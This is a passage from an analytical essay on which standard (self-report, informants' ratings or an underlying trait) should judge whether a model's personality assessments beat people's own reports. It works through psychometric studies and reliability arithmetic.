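Researchers could look for such errors by collecting many reports of specific worries or by observing outward signs of anxiety, but the two methods may disagree. In an experiment that Wilson and Dunn describe, people's own reports of anxiety during an interview were related to their stated self-esteem, while the interviewer's ratings of their nonverbal anxiety were related to their implicit self-esteem. That result doesn't show which measure of anxiety was right. Vazire and Mehl accept that for some parts of inner life, a test that doesn't rely on self-report is impossible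 by definition.

People can be wrong about how talkative they are, and recording them can show it. Vazire and Mehl had 80 students rate how much they did various things compared with the average person. For the next four days, the students wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and research assistants coded what they heard. The students' ratings correlated 0.37 with how often they were on the phone and 0.25 with how often they talked in a group. For talking one-on-one, the correlation was −0.06, so their ratings had almost no relation to how often they did it.

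Across 20 behaviours, the average correlation between students' self-reports and four days of recordings was 0.26. This probably understates how well the students knew themselves, because four days is a small sample and they had to guess what the average person does. Still, if a model's estimate of talkativeness matched a longer set of recordings better than self-reports did, there would be a straightforward case for preferring the model.

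People have the best evidence of how considerate they are if "considerate" means having good intentions, but they can be wrong if it means treating others well, because they may not notice how they come across. Funder's chapter describes a "fish-and-water effect", in which someone who has always been kind, or always rude, doesn't realise that their behaviour is unusual. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* gives Wilson's example of Henry Higgins in *My Fair Lady*, who thinks he is shy and can't understand why his housekeeper finds him bossy.

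Recordings or other people's reactions could show that someone like Higgins is wrong. Bollich and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Everyday Moral Behaviors*, coded acts such as showing sympathy and gratitude from recordings of daily life. Differences between people in these acts were about as stable as differences in how often they used words like prepositions and articles. These counts are a useful check, but a selfish person can also thank people often.

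Some evidence also suggests that people know this side of themselves fairly well. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, self-reported compassion correlated 0.74 with informants' ratings of agreeableness. That correlation is surprisingly high, given that agreement between informants was only 0.29 to 0.35 on the Big Five, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the 0.74 figure.

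### The limits of introspection

The best-known psychological evidence against introspection concerns people's explanations of their choices. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people who said they preferred a product for its quality, when the products were identical and position had apparently determined their preference. Wilson later conceded that the argument was wrong about responses caused by the conscious self. The evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt someone's explanation of why they avoid parties, but a weaker reason to doubt their report that they avoid them.

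Wilson and Dunn argue more broadly that much of the mind is closed to introspection because of how the mind works, whether or not people repress anything. For example, psychologists have scored people's motives from the stories they tell about photographs, and these scores correlate only weakly with the motives people report. Again, this could mean that one measure is poor or that the two measure different things.

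Wilson and Dunn argue that introspection partly involves building a plausible story from the thoughts one can reach. If so, asking people to think harder about a questionnaire may not improve their answers. In experiments Wilson and Dunn review, people who analysed the reasons for their feelings became worse at predicting their own behaviour.

Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that people make large mistakes about their current experiences. Most people he asks think they see a wide area of their desk in sharp detail all at once. When he has them fix their eyes on one point and attend to what lies around it, most conclude that the clear area is tiny and that they were wrong. Someone could object that he is using introspection to correct introspection. He replies that it doesn't matter which answer is right, because people looked carefully both times and gave incompatible answers.

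This is a strong argument against infallibility, but its example is very different from the questions on a personality questionnaire. A person can be confused about the edges of their visual field and still know that they often feel sad. To show that people's reports are a poor standard for feelings, a critic would need to show that another source does better, and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't show that.

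### Self-flattery

Another common objection is that people describe themselves too generously. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* (Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly, 2019) tested this in a meta-analysis of 152 samples with 33,033 participants. It compared people's average self-ratings on the Big Five with informants' average ratings of them. The average difference was −0.038 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The researchers found moderate differences only when the other raters were strangers, and concluded that people are critical of those they don't know. Someone who compares self-reports with strangers' ratings based on a video could therefore mistake the strangers' harshness for self-flattery.

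The meta-analysis is good evidence against the idea that people generally rate themselves more favourably than those who know them do. It is weaker evidence that they don't flatter themselves, because their friends may flatter them too. In Vazire and Mehl's study, both the students and their informants tended to say that the student laughed more than average and argued less, and both groups were about equally biased.

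It also doesn't show that individuals rate themselves accurately. Florida Tech's *Self-Report Accuracy*, a university summary of the meta-analysis, reports that self-ratings and ratings from family and friends had the same average and variability, and concludes that self-reports usually represent us accurately. That doesn't follow. Suppose friends correctly rate four people's conscientiousness as 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the four rate themselves 5, 4, 3 and 2. Both sets of ratings have an average of 3.5 and the same spread, but the self-ratings rank the four people in reverse order. Less extreme errors can also cancel out if some people overrate themselves and others underrate themselves.

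Conversely, if everyone added one point to their own score, the average would be wrong, but people would still be ranked correctly and their scores would correlate perfectly with the true ones. For most personality research, such uniform flattery would do little harm. The damage comes from some people flattering themselves more than others, which a comparison of averages can't detect.

### Asking people many times

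Self-reports can be improved by asking about the last hour instead of life in general, which relies less on memory, and by asking repeatedly, which averages out random error. If the errors in separate reports are independent, averaging *n* reports divides the typical error by √*n*, so averaging 12 reports reduces it to about 29% of the error in a single report.

In Sun and Vazire's (2019) *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, participants rated their own personality four times a day for a week while wearing a recorder, and observers rated them from the recordings. The study had 2,938 observations from 248 people, or about 12 each. People's self-ratings tracked the observers' ratings for changes in extraversion and conscientiousness, but the evidence for agreeableness was weaker.

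*Most of us have some insight into our personality traits* (Singal, 2018), an account of an earlier version of the study, reports that agreement was low for neuroticism as well as agreeableness, but that Sun and Vazire interpreted the two results differently. They suggested that people may lack insight into their own agreeableness because it shows mainly in how they treat others. For neuroticism, they thought it more likely that the observers couldn't hear what the person was feeling. Both interpretations are sensible, but they rest on a prior view of who can better judge each trait, because low agreement by itself could mean that either side was wrong.

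Averaged momentary reports are probably the best standard we have for how anxious or cheerful someone usually feels. They don't solve the problem of measuring considerateness, because someone who doesn't notice their own rudeness can miss it in every report. They also give ordinary self-ratings an advantage over other judges' ratings, because the same person supplies both the self-rating and the standard. Vazire and Mehl make this criticism of earlier studies in which self-ratings predicted people's own reports of their emotions and daily lives better than informant ratings did.

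### Asking people to confirm the verdict

A developer could also show people the model's description of them and ask whether it is accurate. If they said yes, and even found it more revealing than their questionnaire results, this might seem to prove that the model's judgments of them were more accurate than their own.

The psychologist Bertram Forer showed in 1949 why a person's own report isn't the standard. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, he describes giving a personality test to 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

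Forer kept the students from seeing each other's sketches and asked each of them to rate how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen students gave it a 5, 18 a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. They also marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average. They rated the test just as highly, though the sketch wasn't based on it, and only one student gave it less than a 4. The student who accepted only five statements still gave the test a 4.

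The experiment involved one class, and no students received a real profile for comparison, so it can't show how much higher an accurate description would have scored. But a sketch with no information about any particular student scored 4.26, which left little room for a higher score.

The students may have been right about the individual statements. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and probably most of them were. Their mistake was to treat statements that fit nearly everyone as evidence that the test had revealed something about them. Forer argued that people differ in the degree to which they have a trait, and someone reading a description of themselves has no good way to tell whether it fits them better than it fits someone else.

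A developer could get around this by showing each person their own profile along with four written for other people and asking them to pick theirs. If the profiles were all generic, people would choose correctly about 20% of the time. A much higher rate would show that the profiles contained information about individuals, but the test would still depend on people recognising themselves. If the model correctly described Henry Higgins as overbearing, he would probably pick someone else's profile, and the test would count that as the model's mistake.

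## The view that the people who know someone are the standard

On this view, the ground truth about someone's personality is what the people who know them agree on. If someone calls himself shy but his friends, relatives and colleagues all find him overbearing, most of us would believe the others. A model outperforms self-report if its scores are closer to their shared judgment than the person's own ratings are.

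### Hofstee's argument for averaging

The psychologist Willem Hofstee argued for this view in *Who should own the definition of personality?* (1994). Every judgment of a person contains some error, and averaging judgments from several people reduces it. Many acquaintances can judge the same person, while a self-report comes from only one, so the averaged judgment of people who know someone well should be the better guide. According to *Unique predictive power of other-rated personality* (Luan, Poorthuis and colleagues, 2019), Hofstee thought this average was the best available reference both for assessing individuals and for deciding what the main traits are.

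If one friend has a settled wrong opinion of someone, the other friends probably don't share it, so averaging their ratings tends to cancel it out. People can rate themselves many times too, but that doesn't correct a settled wrong opinion of themselves.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* informants:

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two informants' ratings. If *r* is 0.30, we would expect the average of five informants' ratings to correlate at 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 0.68, with the average from five other informants of the same kind. With ten informants in each group, the expected correlation would be 0.81.

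A correlation of 0.30 is realistic. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined results from 263 samples with 44,178 people. Across all kinds of informant, the average correlation between two informants was between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the trait. Few studies collect enough ratings to make up for agreement this low. Vazire and Mehl's study of students who wore recorders had just over two informants per student, and the average of the informants' ratings had a reliability of only 0.49.

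### Errors that informants share

Informants can agree because they all see the person accurately or because they have all made the same mistake. Averaging their ratings removes only the errors that differ from one informant to another.

Suppose two informants' ratings correlate at 0.30, and a third of that agreement is shared bias. The variance in one informant's ratings is then 0.20 from the true score, 0.10 from shared bias and 0.70 from that informant's own errors. If these parts are independent, the average of *k* informants has a correlation with the truth of

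√(0.20 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70/*k*))

The table compares this case with one where the informants share no bias and one where half of their agreement is bias.

| Informants | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the truth: no shared bias | A third of agreement is bias | Half of agreement is bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
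| 21 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The self-report in the earlier worked example correlated 0.77 with the truth. Four informants would beat it if they shared no bias. If a third of their agreement were bias, it would take 21 informants to match the self-report, and if half were bias, no number would be enough. The reliability is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to tell which one we are in.

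Strangers' agreement about someone may greatly overstate their accuracy. In Connelly and Ones's data, two strangers' ratings of someone's openness correlated at 0.30, but a stranger's rating correlated at only 0.12 with the person's own. For friends, the figures were 0.43 and 0.37. Connelly and Ones suggest that strangers agree partly because they all saw the same few minutes of behaviour and partly because they apply the same stereotypes.

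### Identity and reputation

Hofstee treats informants as the best measure of a person's traits. The psychologist Robert Hogan separates two things we call personality. Identity covers people's inner motives and their own sense of who they are, and reputation is how they come across to others. If Hogan is right, Higgins has a shy identity and a bossy reputation, and he and his housekeeper may not be disagreeing about any single fact.

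What counts as an error depends on whether the ratings are meant to measure a person's traits or their reputation. If all of someone's acquaintances share a prejudice about them, their average rating measures the person's traits less accurately. But the prejudice is part of the person's reputation, so a measure of reputation should include it. For reputation, the average rating from everyone who knows the person is correct by definition.

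Informants are an unassailable standard, but only for claims about a person's reputation. A successful con artist has a reputation for honesty, so a model that rated them as dishonest would be wrong by this standard, even though they are dishonest. People who say that a model judges personality well usually mean that it is right about what someone is like, not about their reputation.

A questionnaire isn't a pure measure of identity either. Connelly and Ones explain that Hogan and his colleagues think people present themselves on questionnaires as they would like others to see them, much as they do in the rest of life.

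Some evidence suggests that people and their informants often judge the same thing. Connelly and Ones describe a 1998 study in which McCrae and colleagues interviewed couples about questionnaire items they had disagreed on. Usually the partners had understood the item differently or thought of different occasions. They much less often had different roles or settings in mind, and almost never said that someone had faked an answer. Differences in how people read an item or which occasions they recall are ordinary measurement errors, which more items and more raters would reduce.

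Connelly and Ones also raise the possibility that the self is just one more rater. Their figures for friends fit this fairly well. Two friends' ratings of the same person correlated at 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the trait, and a friend's rating correlated with the person's own at 0.29 to 0.40. Friends therefore agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the person they were rating.

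### Tests against observed behaviour

If informants are more accurate than the self, their ratings should match people's behaviour better than self-ratings do. In 1996, Kolar, Funder and Colvin compared participants' self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings of them with the participants' videotaped behaviour in a laboratory. According to Vazire and Mehl, the average correlation with the coded behaviour was 0.44 for acquaintances and 0.28 for the participants themselves. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* reports that acquaintances did better in nearly every comparison, including talkativeness, assertiveness and even feeling cheated by life, which one might expect people to know best about themselves.

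These results may overstate how accurate informants are, because the people coding the tapes also judge from outside. If friends and coders both mistake a loud voice for confidence, they will agree with each other and the participant's self-report will look wrong. Vazire and Mehl describe a group exercise with the same problem. Participants' agreement with psychologists' ratings of performance was 0.84 when they judged their peers and 0.58 when they judged themselves.

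Vazire and Mehl's own recordings are less open to this objection, since the coders mostly noted simple facts, such as whether the student was on the phone or the television was on. The students nominated friends, parents and romantic partners to rate the same 20 behaviours. On average, the informants' combined ratings correlated 0.26 with the recordings, the same as the students' own ratings, and a single friend's ratings correlated 0.23.

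The informants were as accurate as the students' self-reports despite several disadvantages. Many were parents or friends from home who hadn't seen the student's daily life that summer, whereas the students could have adjusted their behaviour to match what they had said about themselves. Each student also had only two or three informants. Ten similar informants would have reached about 0.34 by the Spearman–Brown formula, though nobody tested this.

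Informants and students were also accurate about different behaviours. Informants were better at predicting how often students attended class (0.33 against 0.07) and talked one-on-one (0.25 against −0.06). Students were better at predicting how often they argued (0.28 against −0.05), but this result is fragile because the recorders picked up arguing in only 0.2% of recordings, or less than one recording per student. Adding either source to the other explained about four percentage points more of the variation in behaviour, so even here informants could not simply replace self-report.

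### Grades, work and later life

Informants' advantage is larger for achievement. Connelly and Ones found that one informant's rating of conscientiousness correlated 0.41 with academic achievement, compared with 0.25 or 0.18 for self-ratings, depending on which earlier meta-analysis is used. For job performance, the correlations were 0.29 for one informant's rating and 0.20 for self-ratings. All of these figures are corrected for error in the grades or performance ratings, but not in the personality ratings.

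The informant results come from only nine samples for academic achievement and seven for job performance, and the self-report results come from different people in different studies. For job performance, the comparison may put informants at a disadvantage, because only the self-report figures include a correction for the narrow range of people employers hire.

A more serious worry is that some informants already knew how well the person was doing. Connelly and Ones excluded cases where the same supervisor rated both personality and performance, but a high-school principal has probably seen a student's grades. The extraversion ratings give some reason to suspect a problem, because informants' ratings correlated 0.35 with academic achievement while self-ratings were almost unrelated to it. The high correlations came from principals, referees and interviewers, and those from friends and classmates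 were much lower or negative. Connelly and Ones suspect that the first group saw ambition and called it extraversion. These informants may also have thought well of good students in every respect.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. Connelly and Ones cite Hülsheger and Connelly's study of 97 people, in which reports from friends outside work predicted job performance considerably better than self-reports did.

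The results for colleagues also show why agreement with self-report is a poor way to choose informants. Colleagues' ratings predicted job performance better than self-ratings did, but their ratings of conscientiousness correlated only 0.18 with self-ratings, slightly above the 0.13 for strangers and well below the 0.46 for spouses. Anyone using self-report as the ground truth would conclude that colleagues barely know the people they work with.

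Length of life is a cleaner test because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Luan and colleagues summarise *Your friends know how long you will live* (2015), a 75-year study by Jackson and colleagues. It found that one friend's ratings didn't predict longevity, but the averaged ratings of three to eight friends did, and better than self-ratings. Hofstee's argument would lead us to expect this pattern. But the traits that predicted longevity were conscientiousness for men, and agreeableness and emotional stability for women, and a split like that can arise by chance when researchers test many combinations.

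Luan and colleagues followed 186 German adolescents, who rated their own personalities at ages 12 and 17. One parent and a best friend also rated them at 12, and both parents did at 17. At 29, the participants reported their education, income, relationships and other outcomes. The team entered self-ratings and one other person's ratings into the same regression to see what each added to the prediction. For education, mothers' ratings of openness at 17 had a standardized coefficient of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for the adolescents' own ratings. Parents' ratings of conscientiousness also predicted education better than self-ratings did.

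The participants reported the outcomes themselves, so the test was, if anything, biased towards self-report. But parents may have based their ratings partly on school marks, which would predict education regardless of the adolescent's personality. Parents' opinions can also change how they bring up a child. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken view of someone may come true, and that a false reputation may affect income. Successful predictions are therefore weaker evidence that informants are right when they, or others who share their opinion, can influence the outcome.

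### Which judge for which trait

*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts whether people or those who know them will better judge a given trait. The prediction depends on the trait's visibility, which is how far it shows in behaviour, and its evaluativeness, which is how much people care about being high or low on it. The self should be better at judging traits that are hard to see, such as neuroticism, because others can't observe private worries. Others should be better at judging highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence or creativity, because people's hopes and fears distort their views of themselves. Self and others should do about equally well on traits that are visible and fairly neutral, such as talkativeness.

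In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire describes results for intelligence and beauty in which some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. People close to them often rated them higher than they rated themselves, but still ranked them in roughly the right order.

Some traits, such as insecurity, are both hard to see and highly evaluative. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire says that strangers and even friends have difficulty judging these traits, and that the best judges are probably people very close to the person.

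Her first test came out as predicted. Friends were better than the participants themselves at predicting behaviour related to openness, such as creativity. Participants were better at predicting anxiety, and the two groups were equally good at predicting talkativeness. Luan and colleagues point out that she didn't directly test conscientiousness or agreeableness.

Later results are mixed. In Luan and colleagues' study, adolescents' own ratings of neuroticism predicted depression at 29 in all four comparisons, and other people's ratings didn't improve the prediction. That fits the model, although the participants also reported their own depression. But parents' ratings of neuroticism predicted education at 29 when the adolescents' ratings didn't. Perhaps adolescents knew best how worried they felt, while parents could see how much worry interfered with their work.

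Agreeableness is harder for the model to explain. The trait is highly evaluative, so others should judge it better than the person does. Yet self-rated agreeableness predicted later wrongdoing, such as stealing and breaking promises, in all four comparisons, and others' ratings in only one, though participants again reported the outcome themselves. Connelly and Ones found that informants tended to disagree about agreeableness even when they knew the person well, and suggest that the ratings depend partly on how much each informant likes the person, so friends also seem to have difficulty judging evaluative traits.

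Vazire and Mehl had earlier tested whether the visibility of their 20 behaviours was related to how accurately people judged them, and found no significant relationship for either judge. They considered this inconclusive because the behaviours were few and all had to be audible. The model is a sensible guide to choosing a judge for private feelings or for public conduct. It is less reliable for choosing a judge for each of the Big Five, because most of those traits include some of both.

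### Chosen friends, single settings and gossip

People usually choose their own informants, and they are unlikely to choose anyone who dislikes them. Like self-flattery, the resulting bias does little harm if everyone's informants are equally generous. Luan and colleagues cite research suggesting that informants' bias is more uniform than people's bias about themselves. But someone who is kind to friends and rude to waiters will still nominate the friends, and averaging ten friends' ratings won't reveal the rudeness.

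Informants may also know only one side of a person. Parents have usually known their children longest, but their ratings agree less with self-ratings than spouses' ratings do. Connelly and Ones suggest that parents may be rating the child they remember rather than the adult, and that they rarely see their children among friends. A researcher can reduce the problem by asking people from different parts of someone's life. These informants will probably agree with each other less than friends from the same group would, and the lower reliability will look like a fault even though the average of their ratings may be more accurate.

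Gossip has the opposite effect. If one friend tells the others about the time someone forgot a birthday, five people may rate that person lower because of one incident that four of them didn't see. Their ratings become more alike and the Spearman–Brown reliability estimate rises, although the researcher has learned nothing new. Choosing informants who don't know each other reduces the effect of gossip, but they may still share stereotypes about, say, age or accent.

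### Whether a model is another informant

A model that reads someone's posts or watches them on video judges from outside, so it is more like an informant than like someone rating themselves. It can't be part of the standard for reputation because it isn't one of the people whose opinions make up that reputation. It can only estimate those opinions. Under Hofstee's argument, however, a model could still serve as one more fallible judge, provided it is well informed and makes different mistakes from the other judges.

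To beat self-report on this standard, a model would have to agree with a group of informants better than the person does. For conscientiousness, Connelly and Ones give correlations of 0.38 between self-ratings and one friend's ratings, and 0.37 between two friends' ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, we would expect self-ratings to correlate about 0.54 with the average of five friends' ratings, so the model's correlation with that average would have to be higher. The informants would have to know the person, so interviewers who only watched the same video as the model wouldn't count.

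A model has some advantages over friends. Friends have to guess what the average person is like, whereas a model can compare someone directly with thousands of others. It can also read everything a person has posted, including posts a friend never saw, and it has no friendship that could bias its judgments.

But it misses most of what happens offline, and text may be a poor substitute. In Connelly and Ones's data, strangers who saw and heard someone behaving naturally agreed at 0.29 to 0.50, depending on the trait, while strangers who had only text or online messages agreed at 0.09 to 0.23. The text figures come from only three or four small samples per trait, and a model may notice patterns in text that people miss, though it still can't recover what the text doesn't contain.

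How much a model would add to a group of friends depends on whether it shares their errors, as well as on its accuracy. In the middle case above, the average of five friends' ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the truth because a third of their agreement was bias. A sixth friend would raise this to 0.69. If we instead added a model that was only as accurate as one friend but whose errors were unrelated to theirs, the correlation would rise to 0.72 with the best weighting, about as much as adding three more friends. If the model had picked up the friends' shared bias, it would add no more than the sixth friend.

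A model's errors depend heavily on its training. A model fitted to self-reports may repeat people's mistakes about themselves, which their friends don't necessarily share. Its scores could then improve on the friends' average for the same reason self-reports do, and add nothing once researchers include the self-reports. To find out, researchers would need self-ratings, friends' ratings and the model's scores for the same people, along with evidence from another source, such as recordings. They could then test whether adding the model's scores improves predictions more than adding another friend's ratings.

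Several language models may not count as independent informants. If six models read the same diary and their scores correlate at 0.80, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.96. The average of six friends whose ratings correlate at 0.30 has a reliability of only 0.72. The friends' average may still be more accurate, because they have seen the person on different occasions, while the models have all read the same few pages and probably learned from much of the same writing.

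## The view that the standard is an underlying trait that every source measures imperfectly

Many measurement specialists take the ground truth to be the trait itself, such as how conscientious someone really is. Nobody can observe the trait directly, so researchers have to infer how accurate self-reports, friends' ratings and models' scores are.

### Testing a measure against a theory

Psychologists' usual approach comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which addresses tests for which no available criterion is good enough to show whether the scores are right. Checking each criterion against a better one would never end, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking the test against a theory instead. The theory describes how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this set of relations a nomological network.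 If the test measures the construct, its scores should show the relations that the theory predicts.

Their example is an imaginary test meant to measure how prone people are to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That is weak evidence that the test measures anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does, although no single correlation would be enough to show that the test measures anxiety.

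On this view, calling a measure the criterion doesn't make it trustworthy. Cronbach and Meehl imagine using a psychiatrist's ratings to check a test of "compulsive rigidity" that is based on whether patients count the dots in a drawing. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. When researchers use self-report to check a model, it is in the same position as the psychiatrist's ratings.

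A test can also become more trusted than the criterion its developers started with. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained about how stupid he was, psychologists would trust the score and look for what was interfering with his schoolwork or the teachers' judgment. A model trained on self-reports could become more trusted than them in the same way, but this would require evidence other than agreement with the self-reports, such as greater reliability or stronger relations with things the trait should affect.

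### From the trait to the score

Funder's realistic accuracy model divides accurate judgment of a person into four steps. The person has to do something relevant to the trait, the information has to be available to the judge, and the judge has to detect it and then use it correctly. Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, applied this framework to a model they had trained on Facebook posts.

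Suppose someone checks every bill twice, which is relevant to conscientiousness. One friend may never be there to see it, another may be in the room but not notice, and a third may notice but take it for stinginess. If each of the four steps (relevance, availability, detection and interpretation) preserved 80% of the information, only about 41% would reach the final judgment.

People have far more information about themselves than a model does, but they may overlook it or use it badly. Park and colleagues' model had only status updates, but they trained it on data from 66,732 people, which helped it detect which words indicate a trait. The word "depression" is a good sign of neuroticism, for example, but people use it so rarely that a model needs many examples to learn this. The regression then set the weight of each word. So a model could beat self-report on a trait that shows clearly in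 posts and still do badly on one that people mostly keep to themselves.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. Correlation with the attribute isn't enough. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the example of bathroom scales, which don't measure height even though height and weight correlate at about 0.80.

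This matters for machine-learning models because they use any input that helps with prediction. Bleidorn and Hopwood (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory*, mention an early Facebook study in which neuroticism correlated 0.18 with the length of people's last names. The correlation was probably chance, but even if it held up in every sample, neuroticism doesn't affect how long a person's surname is. They also note that Liking "Hello Kitty" predicted both youth and low conscientiousness. Because older adults tend to be more conscientious, a model could predict conscientiousness fairly well just by estimating people's ages. One check is whether its scores still predict conscientiousness among people of the same age.

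Borsboom treats validity as a yes-or-no matter and a test's precision as a separate question. If that's right, we need some reason to think the model and the self-report both respond to the trait before it makes sense to ask which is more accurate.

### Separating the trait from the method

Two scores can agree because they reflect the same trait or because they come from the same method. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Park and colleagues did this for the Big Five in 4,824 people whose data they hadn't used for training. Here are their results for two of the traits:

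| | Self-report: conscientiousness | Self-report: agreeableness | Model: conscientiousness | Model: agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: conscientiousness | – | | | |
| Self-report: agreeableness | 0.17 | – | | |
| Model: conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.17 | – | |
| Model: agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.44 | – |

The correlations for the same trait measured by different methods are 0.37 and 0.35. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, which are both 0.17. The model therefore picks up something about conscientiousness in particular, not just a general impression of whether someone is a good person.

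Discriminant validity is how well a method distinguishes different traits, and the model does badly on it. The model's conscientiousness scores correlate more with its own agreeableness scores (0.44) than with people's self-reported conscientiousness (0.37). Self-reported conscientiousness and agreeableness correlate at only 0.17. Across all five traits, the average correlation between different traits (ignoring sign) was 0.29 for the model and 0.19 for the questionnaires.

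Park and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same words for both traits. Words like "great" and "wonderful" were associated with high scores on both, and swearing with low scores. A model that only counted swearwords would produce perfectly correlated scores for the two traits, and those scores could still agree somewhat with each self-report. Removing the shared words would probably help to separate the traits, but Park and colleagues expect that it would also reduce agreement with self-report. A developer who judges a model only by that agreement has no reason to remove the shared words.

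Questionnaires may have such problems even when the correlations between their scores are low. *What Personality Scales Measure*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that people's answers are systematically biased by their own ideas about personality. For example, someone who assumes that hard-working people are also kind may describe themselves accordingly.

The language models that rated people's video diaries passed one of these tests. Ringwald and colleagues found that the models' scores for each mental health domain correlated more strongly with self-reports of that domain than with self-reports of the others. Nobody had trained the models on those self-reports, so the result is better evidence that their scores distinguish the domains than it would be if the models had been fitted to the questionnaire.

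### Estimating accuracy from three sources

With a self-report, an informant's rating and a model's score for the same people, we can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing the truth. Write *s*, *i* and *m* for their correlations with the trait. If their errors are independent, two sources can agree only because both reflect the trait, so

self–informant correlation = *s* × *i*

self–model correlation = *s* × *m*

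informant–model correlation = *i* × *m*

Suppose self-report correlates 0.5 with the informant's rating and 0.6 with the model's, and the informant's and model's ratings correlate 0.4 with each other. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives *s*², where *s* is the correlation between self-report and the trait. So *s* is √(0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.87. The same method gives 0.58 for the informant and 0.69 for the model.

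These estimates can be badly wrong if two sources share a bias. If 0.1 of the 0.6 came from biases that the model learned from its labels, we should use 0.5 instead. The table also shows the effect of a bias shared by the person and the informant, perhaps because the friend believes the person's account of themselves.

| | Estimated accuracy if errors are independent | If 0.1 of the self–model correlation is bias | If 0.1 of the self–informant correlation is bias |
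|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Informant | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Model | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Training on self-reports therefore violates the assumption the method needs. In this example, it makes the model look more accurate than the informant even though they are equally accurate.

It doesn't change which of the model and the self-report comes out ahead, however. Dividing the third equation by the first gives

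*m* ÷ *s* = informant–model correlation ÷ self–informant correlation

The ratio doesn't include the self–model correlation, so bias in that correlation doesn't affect it. Here the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, so the model is 80% as accurate as self-report whether or not it learned people's biases. To be more accurate than self-report, it would again have to agree with informants better than people's own ratings do. This comparison is a much better test than agreement with self-report, provided that the informants' errors are unrelated to both the person's and the model's.

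Park and colleagues had friends' ratings for 745 people. On average, the model's scores correlated 0.39 with self-reports and 0.24 with friends' ratings, and self-reports correlated 0.32 with friends' ratings. If the errors are independent, the estimated accuracies are 0.72 for self-report, 0.54 for the model and 0.44 for the friends. The friends rated each trait with only two questions, so the 0.44 is weak evidence of how well friends can judge people. If 0.1 of the 0.39 correlation between the model and self-report were learned bias, the estimates would fall to 0.62 for self-report and 0.47 for the model, and rise to 0.51 for the friends, slightly above the model.

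Openness was an exception. Friends' ratings correlated 0.30 with the model's scores and 0.25 with self-report, which would make the model about 20% more accurate. I'm wary of this result because, with 745 people, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. The friends had also probably read many of the status updates the model used, so both sets of scores may be too high for someone who posts about philosophy but has little interest in new ideas.

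With only three sources, we can't tell which errors are shared, because calculating the three accuracies uses all three correlations. A fourth source, such as recordings of behaviour, raises the number of correlations to six. If all the errors are independent, multiplying the correlation within one pair of sources by the correlation within the other pair should give the same result however we split the four sources into pairs.

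Suppose the true accuracies are those in the middle column of the table, and the recordings correlate at 0.50 with the trait. The product is 0.16 when we pair self-report with either the informant or the recordings, but 0.19 when we pair it with the model. The higher product suggests that one of its pairs (here, self-report and the model) shares a bias. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take a large sample.

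### Trait, reputation and identity

The three-source estimate treats anything that friends see and the person doesn't as error. The trait-reputation-identity model, which Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly published in 2016, gives it a place of its own. It divides ratings as follows, with a weight for each part that I leave out here:

self-rating = trait + identity + error

informant's rating = trait + reputation + that informant's own error

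*A scoping review on innovative methods for personality observation* describes the trait in this model as a general factor that captures what the ratings have in common. Identity is the part of a person's self-view that others don't share, and reputation is the part of informants' views that they share with each other but not with the person. Researchers need at least two informants to separate reputation from an individual informant's mistakes.

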